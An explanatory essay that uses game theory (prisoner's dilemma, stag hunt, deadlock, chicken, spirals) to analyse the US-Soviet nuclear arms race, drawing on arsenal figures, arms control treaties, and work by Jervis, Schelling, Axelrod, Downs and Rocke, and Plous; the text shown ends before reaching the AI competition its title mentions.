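# Was the Cold War nuclear arms race a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a spiral? The arms control record and what it implies for AI competition

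## What does it mean to call an arms race a game?

The nuclear arms race was the competition in nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Political scientists have long described it with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, but they have never agreed on which game it was. Some call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side was better off arming whatever the other did. Others call it a stag hunt, in which each side would have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same. Still others see a spiral of mutual fear, or a deadlock in which at least one government did not want limits. Each description implies a different remedy, and the dispute now extends to AI, where writers apply the same models to the United States and China.

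### The competition and its treaties

The United States had about 200 nuclear weapons in 1949, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). By 1953, both the United States and the Soviet Union had developed hydrogen bombs, which were roughly a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The American stockpile grew first, peaking at 31,255 warheads in 1967, by the official count in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

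Soviet totals are outsiders' estimates. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which uses figures from the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, puts the Soviet stockpile at about 8,300 in 1967 and shows it overtaking the American one in 1978. It gives 45,000 for the Soviet peak in 1986, while Time gives 40,159. The United States had 23,317 warheads that year, and 19,008 by 1991. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the world peak in 1986 at about 70,300, which fits only the higher Soviet figure. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that the world's nuclear powers built some 125,000 warheads over that period, 97 percent of them by the United States and the Soviet Union or its successor, Russia.

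From 1963 on, the two governments also negotiated. The Arms Control Association and Atomic Archive's *Arms Control Treaties* between them list these main agreements of the Cold War:

| Signed | Agreement | Terms and fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Hot Line Agreement | Set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies |
| 1963 | Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground |
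| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Held each side to 200, later 100, interceptors against incoming missiles; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 1972 | Interim Agreement, the other product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) | Froze silos for intercontinental missiles at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, and capped launch tubes on submarines; expired in 1977 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Would have allowed each side 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers; never entered into force |
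| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, of which the two sides destroyed 2,692; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | Cut each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 deployed warheads, with inspectors on site; expired in 2009 |

The last treaty in this line, New START of 2010, bound the United States and Russia until 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its expiry left no legally binding limit on either arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

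### Players, choices and ranks

A game in the technical sense consists of players, a list of choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The simplest model of an arms race has two players, the American and Soviet governments, and gives each of them two choices, to refrain or to arm. That makes four possible outcomes. Seen from one side, they carry four standard letters:

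- T, for temptation: this side arms while the other refrains.
- R, for reward: both refrain.
- P, for punishment: both arm.
- S, for the sucker's payoff: this side refrains while the other arms.

The payoffs here are ordinal, meaning that they only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the one a government likes best to 1 for the one it likes least. A 4 does not mean that an outcome is twice as good as a 2. Ranks are enough to tell one game from another, but working out how much risk a government should accept for the sake of restraint also requires the sizes of the payoffs.

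The ranks come from officials' judgement, and officials looking at the same facts may disagree. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two camps disagreed about how bad S would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the bomb first.

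Analysts predict how a game will go by looking for its equilibrium. A player's best response is the choice that serves it best given what the other player does. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Analysts find an equilibrium by fixing one player's choice, comparing how the other player ranks the two outcomes that remain, and repeating this for each choice and each player.

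This account simplifies by treating a government as a single decision-maker. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that governments contain factions and bureaucracies. Arms suppliers and defence planners, for instance, tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in return for a rival's concession.

### Four games

In the tables below, the American rank comes first in each cell and the Soviet rank second.

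The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, though both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both informed.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

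If the Soviet Union refrains, the United States gets 3 by refraining and 4 by arming, so it arms. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by refraining and 2 by arming, so it still arms. The Soviet government faces the same comparisons, so the only equilibrium is the cell in which both arm and each gets 2. Both would prefer the cell in which both refrain and each gets 3, but neither would stay there, because each could get 4 by arming alone.

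In a stag hunt, the payoffs are ordered R > T > P > S. Some versions let T and P tie, which changes nothing below. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

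If the Soviet Union refrains, the United States gets 4 by refraining and 3 by arming, so it refrains. If the Soviet Union arms, the United States gets 1 by refraining and 2 by arming, so it arms. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both refrain and one where both arm. Both governments prefer the first, but which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S.

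| Deadlock | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 2 if the other side refrains, and 3 instead of 1 if the other side arms. Both sides therefore arm, but here no other outcome would be better for both, so they have nothing to negotiate about. One government with these ranks is enough to produce this result, even if its rival has stag hunt ranks. The first government will arm in any case, and the rival, seeing that, will arm too, because it ranks both sides arming at 2 and refraining alone at 1.

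In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The payoff order is T > R > S > P, since a collision is worse than losing face.

| Chicken | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, a side does better to arm if the other refrains (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to refrain if the other arms (2 rather than 1). In each of the two equilibria, one side arms and the other refrains. Chicken fits a crisis, where the clash itself is the worst outcome, better than it fits a slow buildup of weapons.

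In the three games other than chicken, a government ranks T above P and P above S. The games differ only in where R ranks: first in the stag hunt, second in the prisoner's dilemma and third in deadlock. The argument over the Cold War is therefore about how much each government valued mutual restraint, which is hard to observe. Two governments that arm year after year may be in any of the three games. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an analyst who sees conflict should consider whether the parties had any common interest before asking why they failed to realise it.

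Officials themselves can overlook R. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked three outcomes. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage; if Russia alone built, Russia would gain an offensive one; and if both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off than before. Since that was still much better than a Russian railway alone, he recommended building. He left out the case in which neither side built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. In the terms used here, he compared P with S but never T with R.

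### The security dilemma is a condition

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. The second state may then arm in reply, even if neither wants anything beyond its own safety. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*

The security dilemma is a fact about weapons and geography that exists before anyone ranks an outcome, although writers often treat it as one of the four games. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to protect its shipping, but any such fleet also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. Bars on a householder's windows, by contrast, provide protection without threatening the neighbours. Jervis introduces the security dilemma as a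 difficulty of international politics that is absent from the stag hunt, and then uses both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to analyse it.

When one side's protection endangers the other, the payoff for being the only side unarmed (S) falls further below the other payoffs. If the weapons are good for attack, the payoff for being the only side armed (T) may also rise. The resulting ranking may be that of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how strong these effects are and what the governments want.

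Unlike a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a spiral is a process over time, in which each side reads the other's precautions as hostile and adds to its own. Two governments with stag hunt preferences can go through this process and end up both arming. A historian who calls the Cold War a spiral and a theorist who calls it a stag hunt may therefore both be right.

Teaching material tends to blur the distinction. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare classifies the security dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma, using the Cold War as its example, and explains that each superpower kept building because it could not be sure the other had stopped. But that uncertainty is a reason to arm in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a government would arm even if it were certain of the other's restraint, because arming would give it a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

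### What counts as cooperating

The tables don't specify what a government refrains from doing. A government can build a weapon, test it, deploy it or fire it, and each is a separate decision that may have its own payoffs. The treaties treated these decisions separately. The 1963 ban covered testing but not building. The Interim Agreement froze the number of silos but didn't limit the number of warheads, so both governments could comply and still add warheads. In the two years after they signed it, the American stockpile grew from 26,516 to 28,537 by the Department of Energy's count, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 14,500 to 17,400 by Norris and Kristensen's estimates.

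Changing the measure can reverse the conclusion about which side was racing. The United States cut its number of warheads by a quarter between 1967 and 1986, while the Soviet Union increased its own about fivefold. But in those years the United States put several separately aimed warheads on single missiles, which few people in Moscow would have seen as restraint. The rivals also disagreed about conduct beyond weapons. Oye notes that they had very different ideas of what violated the terms of détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s.

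The largest difference is between deciding whether to build an arsenal and deciding whether to use it first. In the second decision, each government chooses to wait or to strike. A government that prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack ranks R above T, but it would still rather strike first than be struck while waiting. These preferences make the game a stag hunt. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined how such a situation can go wrong between two rational players. Each starts with a small fear of attack, then has to allow for the other's fear, and for the other's fear of its own fear. Schelling asked whether this compounding could by itself raise the chance of war.

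The strength of the motive to strike depends on what an attack would achieve. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, expresses this as a formula. Let D1 be the damage the Soviet Union suffers if the United States strikes first, and D2 the damage it suffers from American retaliation after a Soviet first strike. The difference D1 − D2 is the extra damage the Soviet Union suffers if it waits and is struck first. If d1 and d2 are the corresponding figures for the United States, the instability of the balance is (D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2).

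On an invented scale, either side can do 100 units of damage by striking first. If each could do only 20 units after being attacked, the product is 80 × 80, or 6,400. If each could still do 90, the product falls to 10 × 10, or 100, even though the arsenals are the same size. The formula measures only mutual fear. It gives zero for the early American monopoly because the Soviet Union could do no nuclear damage, although Moscow still had reason to fear an American attack.

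A measure that looks like arming in the building game may therefore promote peace in the striking game. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, observed that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual disarmament conclusion about missile limits. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the other side. If a treaty allows 20 missiles a side, an attacker who fires all 20 leaves the victim about 10 to retaliate with. If it allows 200, the victim keeps about 100. The lower limit reduces the number of weapons but improves the prospects of whoever strikes first.

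The two games also differ in whether they repeat. Oye compares a surprise attack to a game played once, because it changes the options in every later round. Governments set military budgets every year, so each side can respond to what the other did the year before.

### Why the label matters

Jervis lists five ways to make mutual restraint more likely: raise R, raise S, lower T, lower P, or strengthen each side's expectation that the other will refrain. Which of these is worth trying depends on the game.

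Trust alone doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would cheat even a partner it trusted completely. The remedy is enforcement, through penalties or the threat of retaliation in later rounds, which removes the gain from cheating. If the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner (T) drops below the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

In a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat a partner who refrains, but each side lacks assurance that the other will refrain. Inspection helps here too, by providing information rather than by catching and punishing violators. It also helps if each side can survive being deceived. Jervis argues that a state in that position can wait to see what the other does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign.

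Neither remedy works in deadlock, where at least one government prefers mutual arming to mutual restraint. That government does not want the treaty that inspectors would enforce, and assurances would not lead it to stop arming because it is not acting out of fear. Nothing helps until its aims change enough that it prefers mutual restraint.

A wrong diagnosis is therefore harmful. If a government disarms first to reassure a rival that ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, the rival gets T and the government gets S. If it mistakes a frightened rival for a determined aggressor and arms to deter it, it gives the rival evidence of a threat, which keeps both of them in the worse equilibrium of the stag hunt.

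## Why was the arms race called a prisoner's dilemma?

Textbooks often use the arms race to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma, as Econlib's *Prisoners' Dilemma* does. The description appealed to theorists because it explained how two governments could keep reaching a result they both disliked without either making a mistake. It also suggested a way out, since players who could not cooperate in a single game can sometimes do so when they play it repeatedly.

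### From RAND to arms control

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game around 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain it to psychologists at Stanford. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. They conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played repeatedly. Early experiments found little cooperation, but *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) reported techniques that increased it and attributed the conflicting results to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

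Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist, applied the prisoner's dilemma to the superpowers. He argued that when each government did what was rational for itself, both ended up worse off, so cleverer strategy on either side could not solve the problem. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described his 1964 book *Strategy and Conscience* as broader than his technical study of the game and more passionate about international affairs.

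Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued for arms control between enemies in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their premise was that military technology could itself cause a war that neither side wanted. The book reached members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration (Gavin, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, 2026).

Schelling's essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, published the year before and reprinted as Schelling (2005), explains how such cooperation could work without trust. The two sides had a common interest in avoiding accidental war and in saving money on weapons programmes that cancelled each other out. Each would keep to an agreement because it knew that if it broke the agreement, the other would too. Schelling thought the nuclear test moratorium then in force already worked this way, although the governments had signed nothing and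 had no inspection rights. He was unsure whether Moscow would go beyond the tacit restraints it already observed.

Schelling was mainly concerned with surprise attack, where the payoffs may be those of a stag hunt, so his case for arms control did not depend on the prisoner's dilemma. Later theorists applied his idea of reciprocity directly to the prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, included arms races among the international problems that often take the form of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Brams (1985), in *Superpower Games*, reached a similar recommendation by a different route. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, examined whether reciprocity would still work under the uncertainty of a real arms race.

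### How repetition can sustain restraint

Suppose that the two governments each choose between refraining and arming every year, with no known final year. Each refrains as long as the other always has, and arms permanently once the other arms. Each values next year's payoff at d times this year's. This discount factor, d, is between 0 and 1, and is lower if a government is impatient or thinks the relationship may end soon.

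A government that refrains every year, facing a rival that does the same, receives:

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

If it cheats, it receives T once and P in every later year:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T, R and P are set equal to their ranks of 4, 3 and 2, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2), or 0.5. Restraint is then an equilibrium if each government values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. Rapoport's own exposition, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses payoffs with the same order but different sizes (10, 1, −1 and −10), which raise the threshold to 9/11, or about 0.82.

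The argument fails if both players know when the game will end. Neither has any reason to refrain from cheating in the last round, because the other cannot retaliate afterwards. Since both expect cheating in the last round whatever they do in the one before, they have no reason to refrain in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* sets out this reasoning for a game of 100 moves.

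Repetition without a known end makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. With d at 0.9, two governments that follow the policy above each earn 30 over the whole future. If one of them always arms instead, it earns 22 and the other earns 19. If both always arm, each earns 20. These totals have the same order as the payoffs in a stag hunt (30 > 22 > 20 > 19). Jervis makes the general point that players can analyse an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma much as they would a stag hunt. Once the future matters enough, each government's best policy depends on whether it expects the other to reciprocate.

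### Tit-for-tat

Permanent retaliation is a severe policy, and Axelrod looked for better ones by holding a computer tournament. Game theorists submitted programs that played the repeated game against each other, with payoffs of 5 for T, 3 for R, 1 for P and 0 for S. The simplest of the fourteen entries, Rapoport's tit-for-tat, won. It cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again. The average score per move rose from 2.10 in the first tournament to 2.60 in the second. Tit-for-tat never outscored the program it was playing, and won by getting the others to cooperate.

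Axelrod concluded that restraint could develop between Washington and Moscow without a treaty or friendship, because they knew they would be dealing with each other for a very long time. He advised each to respond quickly when the other tested the limits of an agreement, because a slow response would suggest that cheating was worthwhile. He also warned against trying to bankrupt a rival. A government that expects to collapse has little future to protect and may escalate while it still can, as Japan did when it attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American sanctions.

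The tournaments are good evidence about which strategies do well in a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't test Axelrod's assumption that the superpowers were in one. He also considered only two players at a time, although retaliation against one rival may alarm a third country. He acknowledged that a realistic account would have to include ideology, bureaucratic politics and leadership.

### What satellites and inspectors contribute

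The threshold of 0.5 assumes that each side discovers cheating after one round. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheat collects T for all of them before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the same payoffs, d must be at least the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79, if cheating takes three rounds to detect, and at least about 0.93 if it takes ten. A government whose d is 0.9 will stay honest if its rival needs six rounds to catch it, but not if the rival needs seven.

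In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring helps by shortening the time during which a side can benefit from cheating. Satellites do this for large construction such as missile silos. They are less useful for tracking small mobile launchers or counting the warheads inside a missile, where inspectors on the ground can help. Axelrod concluded that an arms control agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they create an advantage too large for retaliation to offset.

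How soon that happens depends on the size of the arsenals. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, argued in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that a treaty should permit enough mobile missiles that any violation large enough to matter would be too large to miss. The limit could be lower with tighter inspection.

Every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma starts afresh. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that real weapons accumulate from year to year and that a government can use them to attack. In his model, two equal states choose each period whether to build one unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker needs m times as many arms as the defender to win. If the states value conquest enough and arms are cheap enough, both build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, which happens at the smallest whole number of units greater than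 1/(m − 1). Each state stops at one unit if an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, at three units if it needs 1.5 times, and at eleven if it needs 1.1 times. In Fearon's model, then, some of the building that a prisoner's dilemma counts as failure makes it safe for both states to stop.

Monitoring can be unreliable as well as slow. In their 1979 article *The Geometry of the Arms Race*, Brams, Morton Davis and Philip Straffin modelled a prisoner's dilemma in which each side detects the other's choice with a given probability. Each side can then adopt conditional cooperation, refraining if it detects restraint and arming if it detects arming.

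A simplified case shows when that is rational. Suppose the Soviet government copies whatever American choice its intelligence reports, and the reports are right with probability p. If the United States refrains, it gets R with probability p and S otherwise. If it arms, it gets P with probability p and T otherwise. Refraining pays if:

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pP + (1 − p)T

which rearranges to:

p ≥ (T − S)/[(T − S) + (R − P)]

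With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, Soviet intelligence must be right at least 75 percent of the time for American restraint to make sense, because the United States gains from restraint only if the Soviet government notices it. Soviet restraint likewise requires American intelligence to be that accurate. Each side therefore has a reason to let the other see its weapons programmes, even though governments usually hide them.

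### Changing the payoffs

We can assess each of Jervis's ways to encourage cooperation by how it changes the threshold for d. The table starts with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and changes one at a time by half a point.

| Change | Threshold for d | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| R rises to 3.5 | 0.25 | Cooperation brings larger benefits, such as trade |
| T falls to 3.5 | 0.33 | A lead in weapons wins no territory or political concessions |
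| P falls to 1.5 | 0.40 | An arms race costs more, or carries a greater risk of war |
| S rises to 1.5 | 0.50 | A state can survive being cheated |

S does not affect the threshold because the formula assumes that the other side has agreed to reciprocate. When a government is unsure of that, S determines how much it risks by cooperating first. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. For this reason, some American analysts around 1960 thought that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened silos, because Moscow would then have less to fear from an American attack and less reason to act hastily.

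Some of these changes can backfire. If mutual arming becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into chicken, and each side may try to frighten the other into giving way. When cooperation brings large gains, each side can also threaten to withhold it. Jervis's safer suggestion is to divide a large bargain into small ones, so that cheating once gains little compared with the cooperation it would end.

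### Would each side have taken the advantage?

All of this matters only if T ranked above R, meaning that each government would have taken a one-sided advantage if it could. The American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile (MIRV) provides some evidence. Kissinger wrote in an essay for Time that the United States went ahead for three reasons. It did not want to give up the one offensive programme it had funded to counter the Soviet missile buildup, it doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough in the foreseeable future to threaten its own, and Moscow had ignored hints about discussing a ban.

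The doubt about Soviet accuracy suggests that officials expected a lasting lead and found it attractive. The other two reasons are ones a government would have if it believed its rival was already arming, and that belief would lead it to arm in a stag hunt too. Kissinger was also explaining a decision he had taken part in, after its drawbacks had become clear.

The United States had uses for a nuclear advantage. Gavin points out that it pursued both stability and coercion, although the two often conflicted, and that Schelling himself recommended both. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed planning for limited nuclear strikes meant mainly to frighten the Soviet leadership. A government that hopes to win concessions through fear may value superiority more than an equal limit on both sides.

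The Soviet Union secretly kept up a biological weapons programme that it had renounced by treaty, which suggests that it preferred T to R. Surveys by the psychologist Scott Plous suggest instead that politicians preferred mutual disarmament to a one-sided lead. The test moratorium is consistent with either preference, since a government might refrain from testing without inspections because it had no wish to cheat or because it feared that the other side would resume testing. The premise is therefore plausible for particular weapons at particular times, but hard to establish for the competition as a whole.

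### When moves are misread

Reciprocity also requires each side to know what the other has done. Permanent retaliation is especially fragile because a single error leads both sides to arm for good. If each government misreads the other's restraint as arming 1 percent of the time, the chance that both will get through fifty rounds without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

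Tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes more easily, but they still lower its payoff. Suppose the United States mistakes Soviet restraint for arming and retaliates. The Soviet Union copies the retaliation in the next round, just as the United States returns to restraint, and the two then take turns arming. With payoffs of 4 and 1 in alternate rounds, each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misreading each move. The programs defected much more, but tit-for-tat still won, partly because a second error could end the cycle started by the first. He suggested answering a provocation with a slightly smaller one, and cited a proposal that NATO move one American division for every three the Soviet Union mobilised.

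Downs and Rocke studied the problem in a setting closer to an arms race. They looked at tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence a rival's policy through its actions instead of through diplomacy. In 1985, for example, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of use by sending submarines to the Antarctic, piling earth over missile silos and putting bombers in storage. It would then invite the Soviet Union to follow within six weeks, and make the arrangement permanent if the Soviets did.

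In the simulations, each state begins by building arms at the rate that is best for it whatever the other does. One state can then cooperate by building less, and its rival may match the reduction, respond with a smaller one, or keep building regardless. Downs and Rocke tested seven strategies against these three kinds of opponent and worked out which was best given a state's beliefs about which kind it faced. Building less wins no cooperation from an opponent that keeps building regardless, so a government has to judge its rival before it knows how the rival will respond.

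They also gave the states a bias in how they perceived each other, based on psychological research into how people overrate their own contributions and misjudge other people's motives. A larger bias made tacit bargaining almost impossible, while they thought a smaller one would be historically naive. In their results, reciprocity through actions alone worked only within a narrow range of conditions, so Axelrod's hope for arms control without treaties looks optimistic.

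Defenders of reciprocity can reply that governments do not have to rely on actions alone, because negotiators can define violations in advance and inspectors can check whether an apparent one is real. Schelling thought that simple, all-or-nothing limits would last longer even without a signed text, because ambiguous behaviour would be less likely to erode a complete halt to testing than a selective one. Negotiation has its own problems, however. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, compared it with tacit bargaining and unilateral action, and included deliberate misrepresentation among the sources of uncertainty, alongside poor intelligence and mistaken interpretation. Better monitoring reduces errors about what a rival has built but does less to correct bias, because officials who already expect hostility can treat an accurate missile count as proof of it.

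## Could it have been a stag hunt, with both sides preferring restraint?

Each of Rousseau's hunters would rather share a stag than eat a rabbit, so none wants to cheat the others. Jervis used them to show that states can arm even when they all want the same thing. In his version, sharing the stag stands for disarmament, and a hunter left waiting alone for the stag stands for a disarmed state among armed ones. If the superpowers had stag hunt preferences, each gave up its first choice, mutual disarmament, because it expected the other to arm.

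A hunter may expect a companion to leave for several reasons. Jervis suggests that the companion might not understand the situation, might be unable to resist a passing rabbit, or might doubt someone else in the party. Voicing the suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others more reason to think the speaker will leave.

States face difficulties that hunters do not. A government that wants peace cannot bind its successors, so its rival has to consider who may hold power in ten years. States also try to protect what they have by controlling land beyond their borders, which alarms their neighbours. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India.

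### How much trust restraint requires

Let q be the probability, in American eyes, that the Soviet Union will refrain. If the United States refrains, it gets R with probability q and S otherwise. If it arms, it gets T with probability q and P otherwise. Refraining pays if:

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P

Collecting the terms gives:

q ≥ (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)]

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of Soviet restraint at which American restraint makes sense. R − T is what the United States gains by refraining if the Soviet Union refrains too, and P − S is what it loses by refraining if the Soviet Union arms. If we treat the stag hunt ranks (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1) as payoff sizes, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5.

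If disarming alone would be a catastrophe, so that S is −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 7/(1 + 7), or 0.875. The United States still likes mutual restraint best, but it will arm even if it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the Soviet Union will refrain. Two sincere governments can therefore fail to agree although each thinks the other is probably sincere. Jervis similarly argues that a hunter who will starve if he does not eat that day is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

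Uncertainty about successors can be enough to make restraint too risky. If Washington is 95 percent sure that the present Soviet leadership will show restraint and sees a 90 percent chance that the next will keep the same policy, its confidence in lasting restraint is about 86 percent, just below the threshold.

A weak preference for restraint has a similar effect. With S back at 1 and T raised to 3.9, almost as high as R, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A government with these payoffs would behave much like one in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would stop if it were nearly certain that its rival had stopped.

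S depends on how vulnerable a state is and how vulnerable its leaders feel. Jervis writes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because the sea protected it, while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for safety, so it kept a larger army. Jervis thinks this may have fed the hostility that France feared, though Britain's more relaxed policy carried the opposite risk, conciliating an aggressor.

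Peace requires each side to be fairly confident that the other is peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a stag hunt in which each player may secretly be a "bad type" that always takes the hostile action. With R at 1, P at 0, T at g and S at −l, they find that peace is possible only if neither side puts the chance of facing a bad type above 1/[1 + l/(1 − g)]. This cutoff is one minus the trust threshold, so with S at −5 on the earlier scale it is 12.5 percent. Suppose everyone knows the United States is peaceful, but Washington sees a 20 percent chance that the Soviet Union is not. Washington arms as a precaution. Moscow knows how Washington sees it, so it expects this and arms too, although it had no doubts about American aims. Even when both sides' estimates are below the cutoff, arming remains an equilibrium.

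It can help if one side moves first. In a second version of the model, the United States moves first, and a peaceful Soviet government copies the move it sees, though it may see it wrongly. The Soviet Union now always arms if the United States does, so the United States can no longer get T. If Moscow sees the move correctly, restraint is the better choice when q is at least (P − S)/(R − S). This lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 with the original payoffs, and from 0.875 to 0.78 with S at −5. Misperception reduces this benefit. With S at −5, moving first stops helping once the chance that Moscow mistakes restraint for arming exceeds about 11 percent.

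### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

These calculations show that a stag hunt could have produced the arms race, but not whether the two governments had stag hunt preferences. For evidence of their preferences, Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model, because each side preferred mutual disarmament to any other outcome but believed that the other would most like to arm alone. He called this a perceptual dilemma.

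The table below shows the game as Washington would see it, with the American rank first in each cell. The American ranks are those of a stag hunt, and the Soviet ranks are those Washington wrongly attributes to Moscow.

| The game as Washington sees it | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

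The Soviet ranks in this table are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Washington therefore expects the Soviet Union to arm, and arms as well, to get 2 instead of 1. Moscow believes the same about the United States and arms for the same reason. Both governments reason correctly from a false belief about the other, and each then sees the other arm as it predicted.

In a stag hunt with known payoffs, each government knows that the other would rather refrain. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so the two need only convince each other that they will choose it, and a conversation might be enough. In a perceptual dilemma, neither side believes that mutual restraint is an equilibrium. A promise to refrain does little to reassure the other side, since a government that wanted a one-sided advantage would make the same promise. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, a perceptual dilemma is a stag hunt in which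 both sides are almost certain that they face a bad type.

Their model assumes that each side at least knows how much the other mistrusts it, and real governments may not. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO could only be a sign of guilt, not fear.

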